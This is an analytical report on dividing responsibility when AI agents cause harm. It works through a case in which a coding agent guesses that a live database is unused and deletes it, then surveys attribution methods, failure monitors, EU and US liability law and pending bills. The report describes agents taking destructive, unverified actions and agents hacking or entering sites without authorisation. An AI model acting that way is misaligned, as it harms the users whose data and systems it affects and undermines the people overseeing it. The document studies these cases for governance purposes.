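Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, report a test of Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, on the same 184 logs. The best method for naming the agent scored 51.1 per cent, and the best for naming the step scored 33.7 per cent. All these models are much weaker than the ones companies were deploying by late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do. They are better evidence of how well models can summarise many failures. Although the models were often wrong about individual runs, they correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents made decisive errors most often. That helps a developer decide which agent to repair, but it doesn't give the dental clinics the explanation they want of one deletion.

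A more lasting problem is that the benchmark requires naming a single culprit. Du and Chen found that in 58.7 per cent of the logs, an agent whose role was to check or direct the others stayed silent through the decisive error, and a different agent was labelled as responsible. In the earlier variation on the database case, one sub-agent guesses that the live database is unused, and another deletes it without checking. Choosing the earliest error puts all the blame on the agent that guessed, so the agent that passed the list along without marking the guesses appears to have done nothing wrong.

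### Certifying a cause from recorded conduct

Du and Chen's system, Audita, is meant to replace the single culprit with a graded finding that a hostile reader can check. It was designed mainly for groups of AI agents and robots in places such as factories. A finding takes several steps:

1. Every participant signs each message it sends, lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and states the effect it intends. A recorder seals the messages in batches, so that others can detect any later change or deletion.
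2. After an accident, the operator defines the harm as a condition that became true, such as "the live database no longer exists". The system traces the listed messages back from that point.
3. It discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome, such as the key held in reserve.
4. It grades the remaining causes with Chockler and Halpern's measure.
5. It reruns the events without each supposed cause, and reports the cause only if the harm becomes less likely by a margin set beforehand.
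6. It then reports separately whether each participant had a duty, whether they breached it, whether the breach made a difference, and how much harm resulted.

An omission can also be a cause, but only if someone had registered a duty to act. If a supervisor had a duty to order a halt and never did, the missing order counts as a separate event in the calculation.

Separating duty from causation protects participants from being framed. Du and Chen simulated 600 incidents in which attackers with valid keys made an innocent participant's routine message set off the harm. The victim was a cause every time, with a degree of 1, but Audita never classified the victim as culpable, because culpability requires that the participant's own recorded conduct breached a duty.

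Du and Chen tested methods of dividing responsibility within teams of models solving school mathematics problems. The error, measured as distance from the correct division, was 0.589 for a language model acting as judge, 0.223 for the Shapley value and 0.159 for Audita. In 300 simulated accidents with no culprit, Audita assigned no blame, while the language models blamed someone in every run even though the prompt allowed them to answer "none".

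The comparison with the Shapley value is less informative than it looks because Du and Chen defined the correct answer using Chockler and Halpern's measure and registered duties, which is also how Audita calculates its findings. A method that divides responsibility differently counts as wrong for that reason alone. Du and Chen also simulated the accidents, though they based the structure of these accidents on 42 public records of robot accidents.

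Audita's guarantees rest on three assumptions that few deployments of agents meet in full.

| Assumption | What it requires | How the database case compares |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reruns | Model weights that do not change and software that gives the same output each time | The model probably runs on the AI company's servers, so investigators could only repeat the run many times and estimate |
| One recorded channel | All influence between participants passes through the signed record | The owner changed the approval setting and the host designed its keys long before the run, outside any shared record |
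| Safe keys | Nobody steals a signing key | The firm had left its hosting key in a project file |

To measure what happens when the second assumption fails, Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of the participants' coordination out of the record. This made 15.7 per cent of the responsibility invisible, though Audita did not shift it onto anyone else. The calculation time also doubles with each additional possible cause, and passes one second at about eight causes.

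A more basic difficulty is that duties must be registered in advance. In the database case, somebody would have had to register a duty for the host to confirm deletions. If the host never accepted one, Audita could report that its conduct contributed to the loss, but not that it was culpable. The rule that protects careful participants therefore also protects a company that has avoided taking on duties. Du and Chen also allow a "reasonable-agent" standard, based on what a sensible participant would have done, but someone has to declare that in advance too. The owner of a single factory can do this, but the five parties to the deletion have no common superior.

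### What the records would have to contain

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* what evidence an inquiry would need when harm comes from a combination of components that each passed their own checks. Provenance here means a record of how an outcome came about and who contributed to it. They want companies to create much of this record before deployment, because investigators cannot reconstruct it from ordinary logs.

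| Record | What an inquiry uses it for | In the database case |
|---|---|---|
| A map from each component to the party that built or maintains it | To know whom to ask | The model to the AI company, the approval setting to the assistant's seller, the delete command to the host |
| A graph of which components can affect which others | To find routes to harm before anyone takes them | The key in the test project reaches the live database |
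| A structured record of each step in the run | To estimate what would have happened without a given decision | The list of databases, the guess, the command and the missing approval |
| What each party knew or should have known | To judge whether the harm was foreseeable | The host's documentation on keys, and any warning the owner saw when she switched approvals off |
| Each party's obligations and powers to intervene | To decide whether an omission was a failure | Whether anyone had agreed to confirm deletions |

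The record of what each party should have known covers what a reasonably informed person in that role would have known, so that a company gains nothing by failing to test its product or write things down. The signed tokens and delegation records described so far would not provide this record.

Hu and colleagues define a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm in the actual run minus its probability if that party's decisions were removed and everything else stayed the same. They make responsibility proportional to this contribution where the party could have foreseen the harm. They assign any remaining responsibility to institutions, such as regulators or standards bodies, that could have closed the gap but didn't.

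The definition is the but-for test expressed in probabilities, and it has the same weakness. In the actual run, with two keys, the probability of deletion is 1. It is also 1 if only one key is missing, so the owner and the seller each contribute zero. The definition would therefore assign all of the responsibility to institutions, although two identifiable parties each left a key where an agent could use it. Chockler and Halpern's measure would avoid this result.

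The experiments in the paper also address a narrower question than responsibility. Hu and colleagues trained monitors on four sets of agent tasks to predict, from the first part of a run, whether it would fail. The monitors did clearly better than chance and flagged patterns such as repeated clicking or a badly chosen search query. A monitor like this might have interrupted the assistant before it sent the delete command. But flagging a bad search query as a warning sign does not establish whose fault it was. Hu and colleagues attribute the query to the developer of the search skill, for not setting limits on what it retrieves, by argument rather than from the experiments.

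The incidents of 2025 and 2026 don't fully support Hu and colleagues' claim that provenance is "the necessary condition for responsible agentic AI". In the Replit and PocketOS cases, ordinary logs and public statements were enough to establish the main facts within days. The records they describe would have helped most in the dispute between Irregular and the AI companies over what each had understood about internet access. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that record-keeping costs money and may favour large companies, but argue that lack of trust holds back adoption more than cost does. That may be true of a hospital choosing a supplier, but a twelve-person firm would probably keep only the records that its suppliers' products create for it.

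### A claim that no division is possible

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that for some systems, better records would not help. They present a theorem that once AI agents in certain arrangements pass a threshold of autonomy, nobody can divide responsibility for every outcome in a way that meets four conditions. (Cobbe and colleagues' "accountability horizon" is a different idea.)

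| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Attributability | Only a participant whose action affected the outcome can bear responsibility for it |
| Foreseeability bound | A participant's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome as they could have foreseen it when they acted |
| Non-vacuity | At least one participant bears more than a token share |
| Completeness | The shares add up to 1 |

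The theorem concerns people and AI agents who influence one another in a loop, such as when a physician's corrections to a model's recommendations change what the model recommends next. Tibebu and Shemtaga describe an agent's autonomy with two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the proportion of its actions that its supervisor would be very unlikely to choose, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They multiply the two for each AI agent in the loop and take the lowest result, called *L* here.

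For a loop with *n* members, the proof runs as follows:

1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop. By attributability, nobody else can bear responsibility for them.
2. To foresee such an outcome, each member has to predict an AI agent whose reasoning is partly hidden. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that no member can foresee it with a probability above 1 − *L*.
3. By the foreseeability bound, no member's share can exceed 1 − *L*, so all the members together can bear at most *n*(1 − *L*).
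4. Completeness requires a total of 1. This is impossible if *n*(1 − *L*) is less than 1, which happens when *L* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

In a loop of three, the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667. If *L* is 0.70, the members can bear at most 3 × 0.30 = 0.90 of the responsibility, and nobody bears the remaining 0.10.

The last two steps are simple arithmetic, so the result depends on whether the conditions are reasonable and the second step is correct. The foreseeability bound is hard to accept because it compares a share of responsibility with a probability. Suppose a driver runs a red light, knowing that there is a 1 per cent chance of hitting someone, and hits a pedestrian. Under the bound, she can bear at most 1 per cent of the responsibility, even if nobody else did anything wrong. The other 99 per cent belongs to no one, although no AI system or loop is involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga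 say that arrangements without loops always allow a full division, but they assume that the foresight of everyone who contributed adds up to at least 1, which is not true in the driver's case.

The second step is also doubtful, because people can predict what an agent will probably do without knowing how it reasons. If an agent deletes the wrong thing in nine runs out of ten, anyone who starts it can foresee a wrong deletion with a probability of about 0.9. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that a member's private information reveals little about the outcome, and infer that the member must give it a low probability, but this does not follow when the outcome is common.

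Real deployments rarely resemble the theorem's setting. In a loop of three, passing the threshold would require more than two-thirds of every AI agent's actions to be ones its supervisor would hardly ever choose. Few companies would keep such an agent running. In the database case, with approvals off and nobody watching, instructions went only one way, so there was no loop. Switching approvals on could have created a loop if the assistant had revised its plan after each refusal, but having a person approve its actions would have kept its autonomy low.

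The theorem also leaves out the parties whose responsibility is hardest to determine. It defines the outcomes as depending only on those inside the loop, but the AI company's training and the host's key design affect almost everything an agent does. The missing 10 per cent may belong to the AI company and the host. AI agents can hold shares, however, so a division that satisfies all four conditions might give most of the responsibility to software, which cannot compensate anyone.

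Tibebu and Shemtaga's own examples all fall below the threshold of 0.667 or outside the theorem. They set *L* at 0.175 for a hospital system and 0.621 for a group of trading agents, and the theorem doesn't apply to a system that drafts policy for officials because it has no loop. The trading system crosses the threshold only when they hypothetically raise its autonomy. These figures are illustrative, and they say that their tests on 3,000 randomly generated groups check the model's consistency, not its fit with real systems.

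They also claim that transparency and audits cannot solve the problem at a fixed level of autonomy. This is partly a matter of definition, because they count a tool that lets a supervisor understand an agent's beliefs as reducing the agent's autonomy. Such a tool would still help in practice.

### From a causal share to blame

Even a perfect causal calculation would not determine how much blame each party deserves. Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame that depends on what a person believed before acting. It is the person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible, weighted by how likely they thought each was. In Chockler and Halpern's example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle holds a live bullet, and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each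 has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose that, when the owner switched approvals off, she thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the agent would try to delete the live database and a 20 per cent chance that the host would carry out the command without asking for confirmation. If nothing else would have stopped the deletion, it would depend on her choice in 0.10 × 0.20 = 2 per cent of the situations she thought possible, so her degree of blame is 0.02. Had she read the host's documentation, she would have known that it never asks for confirmation, and her degree of blame would be 0.10, but her degree of responsibility for the actual deletion is 1 in both cases.

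Chockler and Halpern's formula cannot determine which of the two figures to use. They point out that a doctor who didn't know a drug's side effects has no blame relative to what he believed, but may have a great deal relative to what he should have known. The founder of PocketOS similarly said he did not know his key could delete data. Whether that excuses him depends on how clearly Railway had explained its keys and how much a customer ought to check.

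When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty and kept the causal facts of their incidents the same, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8 per cent of cases.

Standards also matter before the calculation starts, because someone has to decide which omissions to count. The maker of the programmer's laptop could have shipped it with software that blocks delete commands, which would have saved the database. Nobody would include the laptop maker, since nobody expects laptops to do this. Whether to include the host depends on whether people expect a host to confirm deletions, which is what the host and its customer would be arguing about.

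Finally, the measures don't account for what each precaution would have cost or why a party left it out. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of their definitions. In the case with four missing safeguards, the host and the dental-software firm both have a degree of responsibility of 1, although the host would have had to spend $60,000 on a confirmation step and the firm only had to move a key out of a project file.

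## How the law divides responsibility among the parties

The law sets some of the standards for what each party should have done, which measures of causation do not provide. It also determines who may sue, what they must prove and which losses count. If the dental-software firm cannot pay the clinics any compensation it owes under its contracts, the clinics need a law that gives them a claim against the companies further up the chain.

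### Roles under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, gives companies duties that apply before anything goes wrong. These duties depend on a company's role, as the Act defines it.

| Role in the Act | Who has it | In the database case |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Whoever develops a model that can do a wide range of tasks and fit into many other systems, and puts it on the market | The AI company |
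| Provider of an AI system | Whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name | The seller of the coding assistant |
| Deployer | Whoever uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes | The dental-software firm |
| None of these | Makers and hosts of tools that are not themselves AI | The hosting company |

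"Provider" covers both the model developer and the scaffold builder. Someone who runs an agent purely as a hobby is not a deployer, which might have excused the anonymous operator in the matplotlib case.

Most of the EU AI Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that certain EU safety laws cover, or if its provider intends it for one of eight sensitive areas, such as education, recruitment or the administration of justice. Providers of these systems must manage the risks, build in automatic logs and make human oversight possible. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the eight areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

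A coding assistant that tidies up databases is not high-risk by this test. General-purpose agents are harder to classify. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft European Commission guidelines that treat general-purpose systems as high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms of service. Under the draft, a disclaimer in the terms is not enough if the provider's other materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

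If the dental-software firm begins using its coding assistant to rank job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, because recruitment is one of the eight areas. A 2026 amendment requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers should not adapt its system for high-risk use. A small firm that overlooks that restriction would take on a provider's duties with no right to the original provider's help.

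Gardhouse and colleagues' main criticism is that the Act's division of duties works only if downstream companies can identify and manage risks using what upstream companies disclose. Since neither side sees enough of the other's part, they think downstream companies also need technical means to monitor an agent or override its actions. They suggest that the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, could pool the information that companies already submit, because no single company can observe how different agents interact.

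Tool providers are mostly outside the Act's main roles, which Gardhouse and colleagues call perhaps the hardest many-hands problem that agents raise. The Act reaches them mainly through contracts. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies tools, services or components for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. The AI Office may draft model terms, but companies need not use them. The clause exempts suppliers who publish their tools under a free and open-source licence, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. A volunteer who publishes a connector for agents therefore need not negotiate with the companies that use it, but those companies must check it without any right to the volunteer's help.

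The clause would not have helped in the database case even if the assistant had been high-risk. It covers tools supplied for the provider's system, but the dental-software firm chose the host and gave the agent the key. The host may never have dealt with the assistant's seller.

Providers of the most capable models have further duties concerning systemic risks, meaning those large enough to affect public health, safety or the EU market as a whole. A voluntary code of practice lists four that these providers must always assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. Under the code, providers should test models together with the tools and scaffolds that bring out the models' abilities. An attack like the one on Hugging Face falls within these categories, but the loss of a few clinics' appointment books would be far too small to count as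 a systemic risk.

The Act gives the clinics no right to sue for compensation. They could complain to a national authority, which can investigate, order changes and impose fines, but the clinics would not receive the money. Enforcement therefore depends on public bodies, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that these have enough staff. The AI Office had about 125 employees in late 2025, while METR employed 30 people to work almost entirely on the risks of frontier models acting as agents. The comparison is rough, partly because the AI Office can appoint outside experts.

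This criticism comes from reading the law, since no authority has yet enforced the high-risk duties against the provider of an agent. Gardhouse and colleagues also concentrate on high-risk agents that use a model with systemic risk. The most duties apply to these agents, so the gaps are probably wider for an ordinary coding assistant.

### Defective products in Europe

A separate EU law, Directive 2024/2853, governs compensation for damage caused by defective products. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while a directive from 1985 still covers older ones. Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove only the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

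The directive counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, and software can also be a component of another product. If a flaw in the AI company's model made the coding assistant defective, an injured person could claim against both the AI company and the assistant's seller. Each would be liable for the full amount and could then try to recover part of it from the other. No contract can limit what they owe the injured person, so neither could defend itself with a term that makes the customer "solely responsible".

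The new rules on evidence address the difficulty of finding out what happened inside a chain of companies. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove fully. Judges can take into account a product's ability to learn after its release and the foreseeable effects of connecting it to other products.

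Under these rules, only natural persons can claim, and only for death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. The clinics cannot claim for their appointment books because they used the data professionally. Lemkin and PocketOS would have had the same problem. A patient who became seriously ill because the deletion made her miss treatment might have a claim, but she would have to show that the assistant was not as safe as people are entitled to expect.

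The directive also leaves out most deployers, because a company that only uses a product is not its manufacturer. Ordinary national fault law would cover the owner's decision to switch approvals off. The directive exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, so it may not cover the developers of some agent scaffolds.

The European Commission had also planned to make fault claims easier to prove. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused a system's harmful output. Companies as well as individuals could have used it. For a system that was not high-risk, such as the coding assistant, courts could have applied the presumption only if they found causation excessively difficult to prove. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would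 withdraw the proposal, although some papers from 2026 still rely on it. The clinics would therefore have to prove fault and causation under national rules, which differ between countries.

### The agent as an instrument in American law

The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, so courts apply older law. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, seems a natural starting point. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) considers a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction does not specify which platforms the agent may use, when it must ask for consent or whether it may delegate to other agents. Agency law has principles for answering such questions about human agents.

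Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling a human agent would work as well on AI agents. A principal can offer an employee a bonus, watch her work or sue her for disloyalty. Such incentives may have little effect on an AI agent, which may also act too fast for anyone to watch and for reasons that may be impossible to interpret. He argues that AI agents need new technical and legal infrastructure.

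Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, an agency relationship requires two persons who both consent to it, and a program cannot consent. As Dickinson Wright explains, the Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so a company cannot excuse itself by saying that its software acted alone. Similarly, under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, an "electronic agent" can bind its user to a contract that no human reviewed.

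A Canadian tribunal reached a comparable result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline argued that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own wrong answer. The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline to what the chatbot had told the customer. The case was easy in one respect, because the customer dealt directly with the deployer and did not need to ask who had built the chatbot.

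Treating an AI agent as a tool can make it harder for victims to recover damages. An employer must usually pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The user of a tool is not automatically liable in this way, so a victim without a contract generally has to show that the user was careless or that the tool was defective.

### Carelessness, defects and joint liability

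To win a negligence claim, the clinics would have to show that a company owed them a duty of care, breached it and caused their loss. The owner's decision to switch approvals off is the easiest breach to identify. To prove a breach by the AI company, the clinics would have to establish how a careful developer would have trained the model, and they would need evidence that the company holds. American litigants can compel opponents to hand over documents, but usually only after a judge has allowed the claim to proceed. The clinics would therefore have to describe how the company was careless before seeing its records.

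Many American courts also apply the economic-loss rule, under which a careless party generally owes nothing to strangers for purely financial losses. The clinics would argue that the deletion damaged their property, but courts have not settled whether deleting data counts as property damage.

Under product liability, claimants might not have to prove carelessness if courts treat agents as products. The Restatement's definition of a product centres on tangible goods, but Dickinson Wright reports that in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) a federal court in Florida let product-liability claims against a chatbot company proceed. According to Senator Hawley's office (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*), the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would settle the question by classifying AI systems as products.

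| Party | The clinics' most promising claim in the United States | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Dental-software firm | Breach of contract | It may be unable to pay |
| Seller of the coding assistant | A defective product, or negligence in letting customers switch approvals off | The economic-loss rule, and the owner's own choice |
| AI company | Negligence in training the model or warning about it | Proving what a careful developer would have done |
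| Hosting company | Negligence in designing its keys and delete command | Showing that it owed a duty to its customer's customers |
| Programmer | Negligence in wording or watching the task | The programmer probably has little money, and the firm normally answers for its employees |

If the clinics proved that several companies were at fault for a single indivisible loss, joint liability would let the clinics collect the full amount from any one of those companies. Suppose a court found four companies equally at fault for the $1,000,000 loss, and the dental-software firm could pay only $100,000. If each company owed only its quarter, the clinics would receive $850,000 (3 × $250,000 + $100,000). Under joint liability they would receive the full amount, and the other three companies would cover the missing $150,000. States differ on this rule. California keeps joint liability for economic losses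 but divides damages for pain and suffering according to fault.

Joint liability solves the problem of a defendant who cannot pay, but the clinics must still prove that each defendant was liable. *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California case, provides a partial exception. Two hunters carelessly fired towards their companion, and he could not prove whose pellet had hit his eye. The court held each of them liable unless he could show that he had not caused the injury. The rule could help if two companies' logs disagreed about whose agent had sent a harmful command. But the victim of an agent, unlike the injured hunter, may not know whether any of the companies was careless.

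### California's bar on the autonomy defence

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the harm. In the database case, the law would stop the AI company, the seller of the assistant and the dental-software firm from making that argument.

The statute does not determine which of them must pay. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, and present evidence that someone else was at fault. For example, the seller could still argue that the owner had turned approvals off, but not that the agent acted autonomously.

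The hosting company may escape even this limited restriction under the statute's wording, because it had not developed, modified or used the AI. It could therefore argue that its customer's agent was the real cause, much as Railway did in public after the PocketOS deletion. AB 316 may also change less than it seems to, since the same excuse failed for Air Canada without any such statute. The statute's main use may be to spare victims an expensive argument about how autonomous a system was.

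### A supplier as agent and a user as intruder

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued the company whose software many employers use to screen job candidates. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and received only rejections, and he claimed discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because employers had allegedly delegated to it the task of rejecting candidates.

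Here the legal "agent" is the company Workday, not its software. The theory works because American anti-discrimination laws extend an employer's liability to its agents, so a victim can bypass the deployers and sue the supplier they all used. But those laws cover discrimination, so the reasoning does not obviously help a clinic whose data has disappeared. The judge later allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of a larger group of applicants, but neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated.

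In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, an appeals court placed responsibility for an AI agent's access to a website on the agent's users. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an AI agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to stop using the agent on Amazon's site. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that the appeals court overturned the order on 4 August, holding that the users had "accessed" Amazon through the agent and that Perplexity had not.

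The court's reasoning depended on Comet needing a user's direction to use Amazon, as Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* explains. Amazon would also have had to prove intentional access without authorisation and a loss of at least $5,000. In September the appeals court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues, and the ruling concerned only whether Amazon was likely to win.

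If other courts follow this reasoning, a website that objects to an agent may have to pursue its own customers rather than the company that built the agent. That seems fair when a customer asks for a particular purchase, but less so when someone gives an agent a vague goal and the agent chooses to enter a site they never mentioned. The ruling also gives OpenAI little help over Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running its own agents.

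The hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agents were doing. Two lawsuits against OpenAI rely on other laws as well. Dickinson Wright reports that a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws. OpenAI has responded by pointing to the technical report it published and the model it held back. Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, partly over claims that the company misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety. Naming Altman avoids having to locate fault inside a large organisation, but the state must still connect him personally to the conduct.

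### Bills in Congress

On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Hawley had described the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The bill would assign different duties to two parties, as MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports:

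- Operators would come under parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking.
- Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that their agents could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either party.

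This division avoids some of the disputes that followed Irregular's tests, because each party would have to answer for its own conduct. A developer could not defend itself merely by showing that the operator had been reckless. But parties tend to dispute standards like "reasonable safeguards", and it is unclear whether "developer" means the company that trains the model, the one that builds the scaffold, or both. The bill does not name tool providers. The bill would probably not help the clinics either, because an agent that deletes the wrong database with a valid key has not obviously hacked anything.

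Sources differ on whether the senators had formally introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that they had, while Dickinson Wright describes it only as announced. In mid-November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed it as a proposal, alongside Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would also make operators and developers of agents liable for hacking. The CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Such a bill could matter more to victims than one that relies on public prosecutors, because victims could bring their own claims.

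Senator Mark Warner introduced a third, similarly named bill, the AI AGENT Act, on 21 July (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). According to Crowell & Moring, it would allow verified agents to use major online platforms and require them to act in consumers' best interests. The bill deals more with access to platforms, the subject of Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, than with compensation.

Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then have majorities in both houses (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) expects new rules to be hard to enact, partly because President Trump opposes measures that might hinder the industry. The accord that he and AI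 executives signed in September is voluntary, so it gives victims no claim.

### Proposals for the remaining gaps

Some lawyers want to help courts better identify human fault without new rules for each party. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that an agent's autonomy hides human choices, while the agent itself cannot bear responsibility because it is not a legal person. In their example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and it creates several sub-agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material.

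The copyright owner has no easy defendant. The user gave a general and lawful instruction, so it is hard to show that the user chose to copy anything or knew that the sub-agents would. The user also did not supervise them. The developer can argue that it sold a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses.

Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine three features of the agent as evidence about the people behind it. The agent's pursuit of a goal would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety design for the standard of care. A graph would then show how the choices of developers, companies that adapted the model, deployers and users combined to produce the harm. The proposal would not make the agent a legal person.

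In the database case, the list of databases the agent had read and its reason for choosing one might show that it had treated a guess as a fact. A court could ask who had trained or configured it to do so. But the claimant has to prove what the developer or user foresaw, and evidence about how an agent predicts outcomes does not establish that. Mukherjee and Chang's graph would also require records from several companies, so it would help the clinics only after they had obtained the evidence. The copyright example exaggerates the difficulty for other harms, because in a negligence claim the clinics would not have to show that anyone intended the deletion or foresaw it in detail.

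Roman law attributed the acts of people without legal personality to someone else. Mukherjee and Chang describe how a master could give a slave a fund, the *peculium*, to manage in business. If the slave traded on the master's direct orders, the master owed the whole debt. Otherwise, the master's liability could be limited to the value of the fund. A deployer could similarly set aside money for an agent, but the deployer would choose the amount. If the dental-software firm had put $5,000 into its assistant's fund and had never ordered the deletion, the clinics might recover only $5,000.

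The law on animals provides a stricter model. Victims cannot sue an animal, so they sue its owner or keeper. In American law, the owner of a wild animal is generally liable for the injuries it causes even if the owner took every precaution. The owner of a domestic animal is strictly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that it had dangerous tendencies unusual for its kind. Applied to agents, the rule for domestic animals would make the deployer liable without proof of carelessness once the deployer had reason to know the agent was dangerous.

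Holding deployers liable for their AI agents, as keepers are liable for their dogs, would give victims a defendant they could often identify. But unlike a breeder, who cannot change a dog's temperament after the sale, an AI company can change the model in thousands of customers' agents at once. If only the deployer had to pay, the AI company would have no more reason to test such a change than it has now. Small deployers could also become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for failures they had little control over.

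In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed making operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable for up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some serious financial losses. The scheme would have covered both the "frontend operator", who controls how the system runs and benefits from it, and, further up the chain, the "backend operator", who continuously defines its features and provides essential support. They would have been jointly liable, and an operator who paid the victim could have recovered part of the money from the other according to how much control each had.

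For an agent, the frontend operator would usually be the deployer, while the backend operator might be the scaffold builder or the model developer. The victim would not need to work out each operator's share of responsibility before receiving compensation. The Commission did not adopt the scheme and instead proposed a fault-based directive, which it later withdrew. The scheme's main weakness for agents is that it depends on a list of high-risk systems, and a general-purpose agent can cause serious harm in a task that nobody thought to list.

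The Parliament also wanted operators of high-risk systems to carry insurance, as drivers must. Insurance would pay the clinics even if the dental-software firm had no money. Insurers could also demand logs or charge less to customers who kept approvals on. An insurer that paid the clinics could then pursue the AI company or the host, and would have more money and expertise to do so than a clinic.

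Compulsory insurance works for cars partly because accidents are mostly independent and insurers have long records of them. Agents from different companies often use the same few models, so one faulty update could produce thousands of claims in the same week. Insurers might respond by charging high prices or excluding the worst losses. If insurance were compulsory, a twelve-person firm that could not afford the premium would have to give up the agent. The insurer would probably ask about the firm's approval settings before asking about the host's delete command.

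## Whether diffused responsibility is a harm or a gap in governance

An insurer could cover the clinics' losses in full even if no one explained to them why their appointment books disappeared. Whether anything would still be wrong depends on why diffused responsibility is bad.

Diffused responsibility can be understood in three ways. The first treats it as a harm in itself, because people are wronged when nobody answers to them, even if they receive compensation. The second treats it as a multiplier, which injures nobody by itself but makes other harms more likely because each party takes less care. It also slows learning, because nobody has to find out what went wrong. The third treats it as a governance gap, a missing rule or missing evidence, which ends once somebody assigns the duties and keeps the records.

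| Reading | How a list of risks should treat it | Sign that the problem has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | As an entry of its own, with its own victims | The people affected have had an answer from someone who owed them one |
| Multiplier | As a factor that raises the likelihood of other entries | Data loss, fraud and other harms become rarer, and the same mistake does not recur |
| Governance gap | As a check on duties and records, outside the list of harms | Every duty has an owner, and every action leaves evidence |

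Frameworks for agent risk mix all three, which is one reason why they put the problem in such different places.

### The same deletion, with and without an answer

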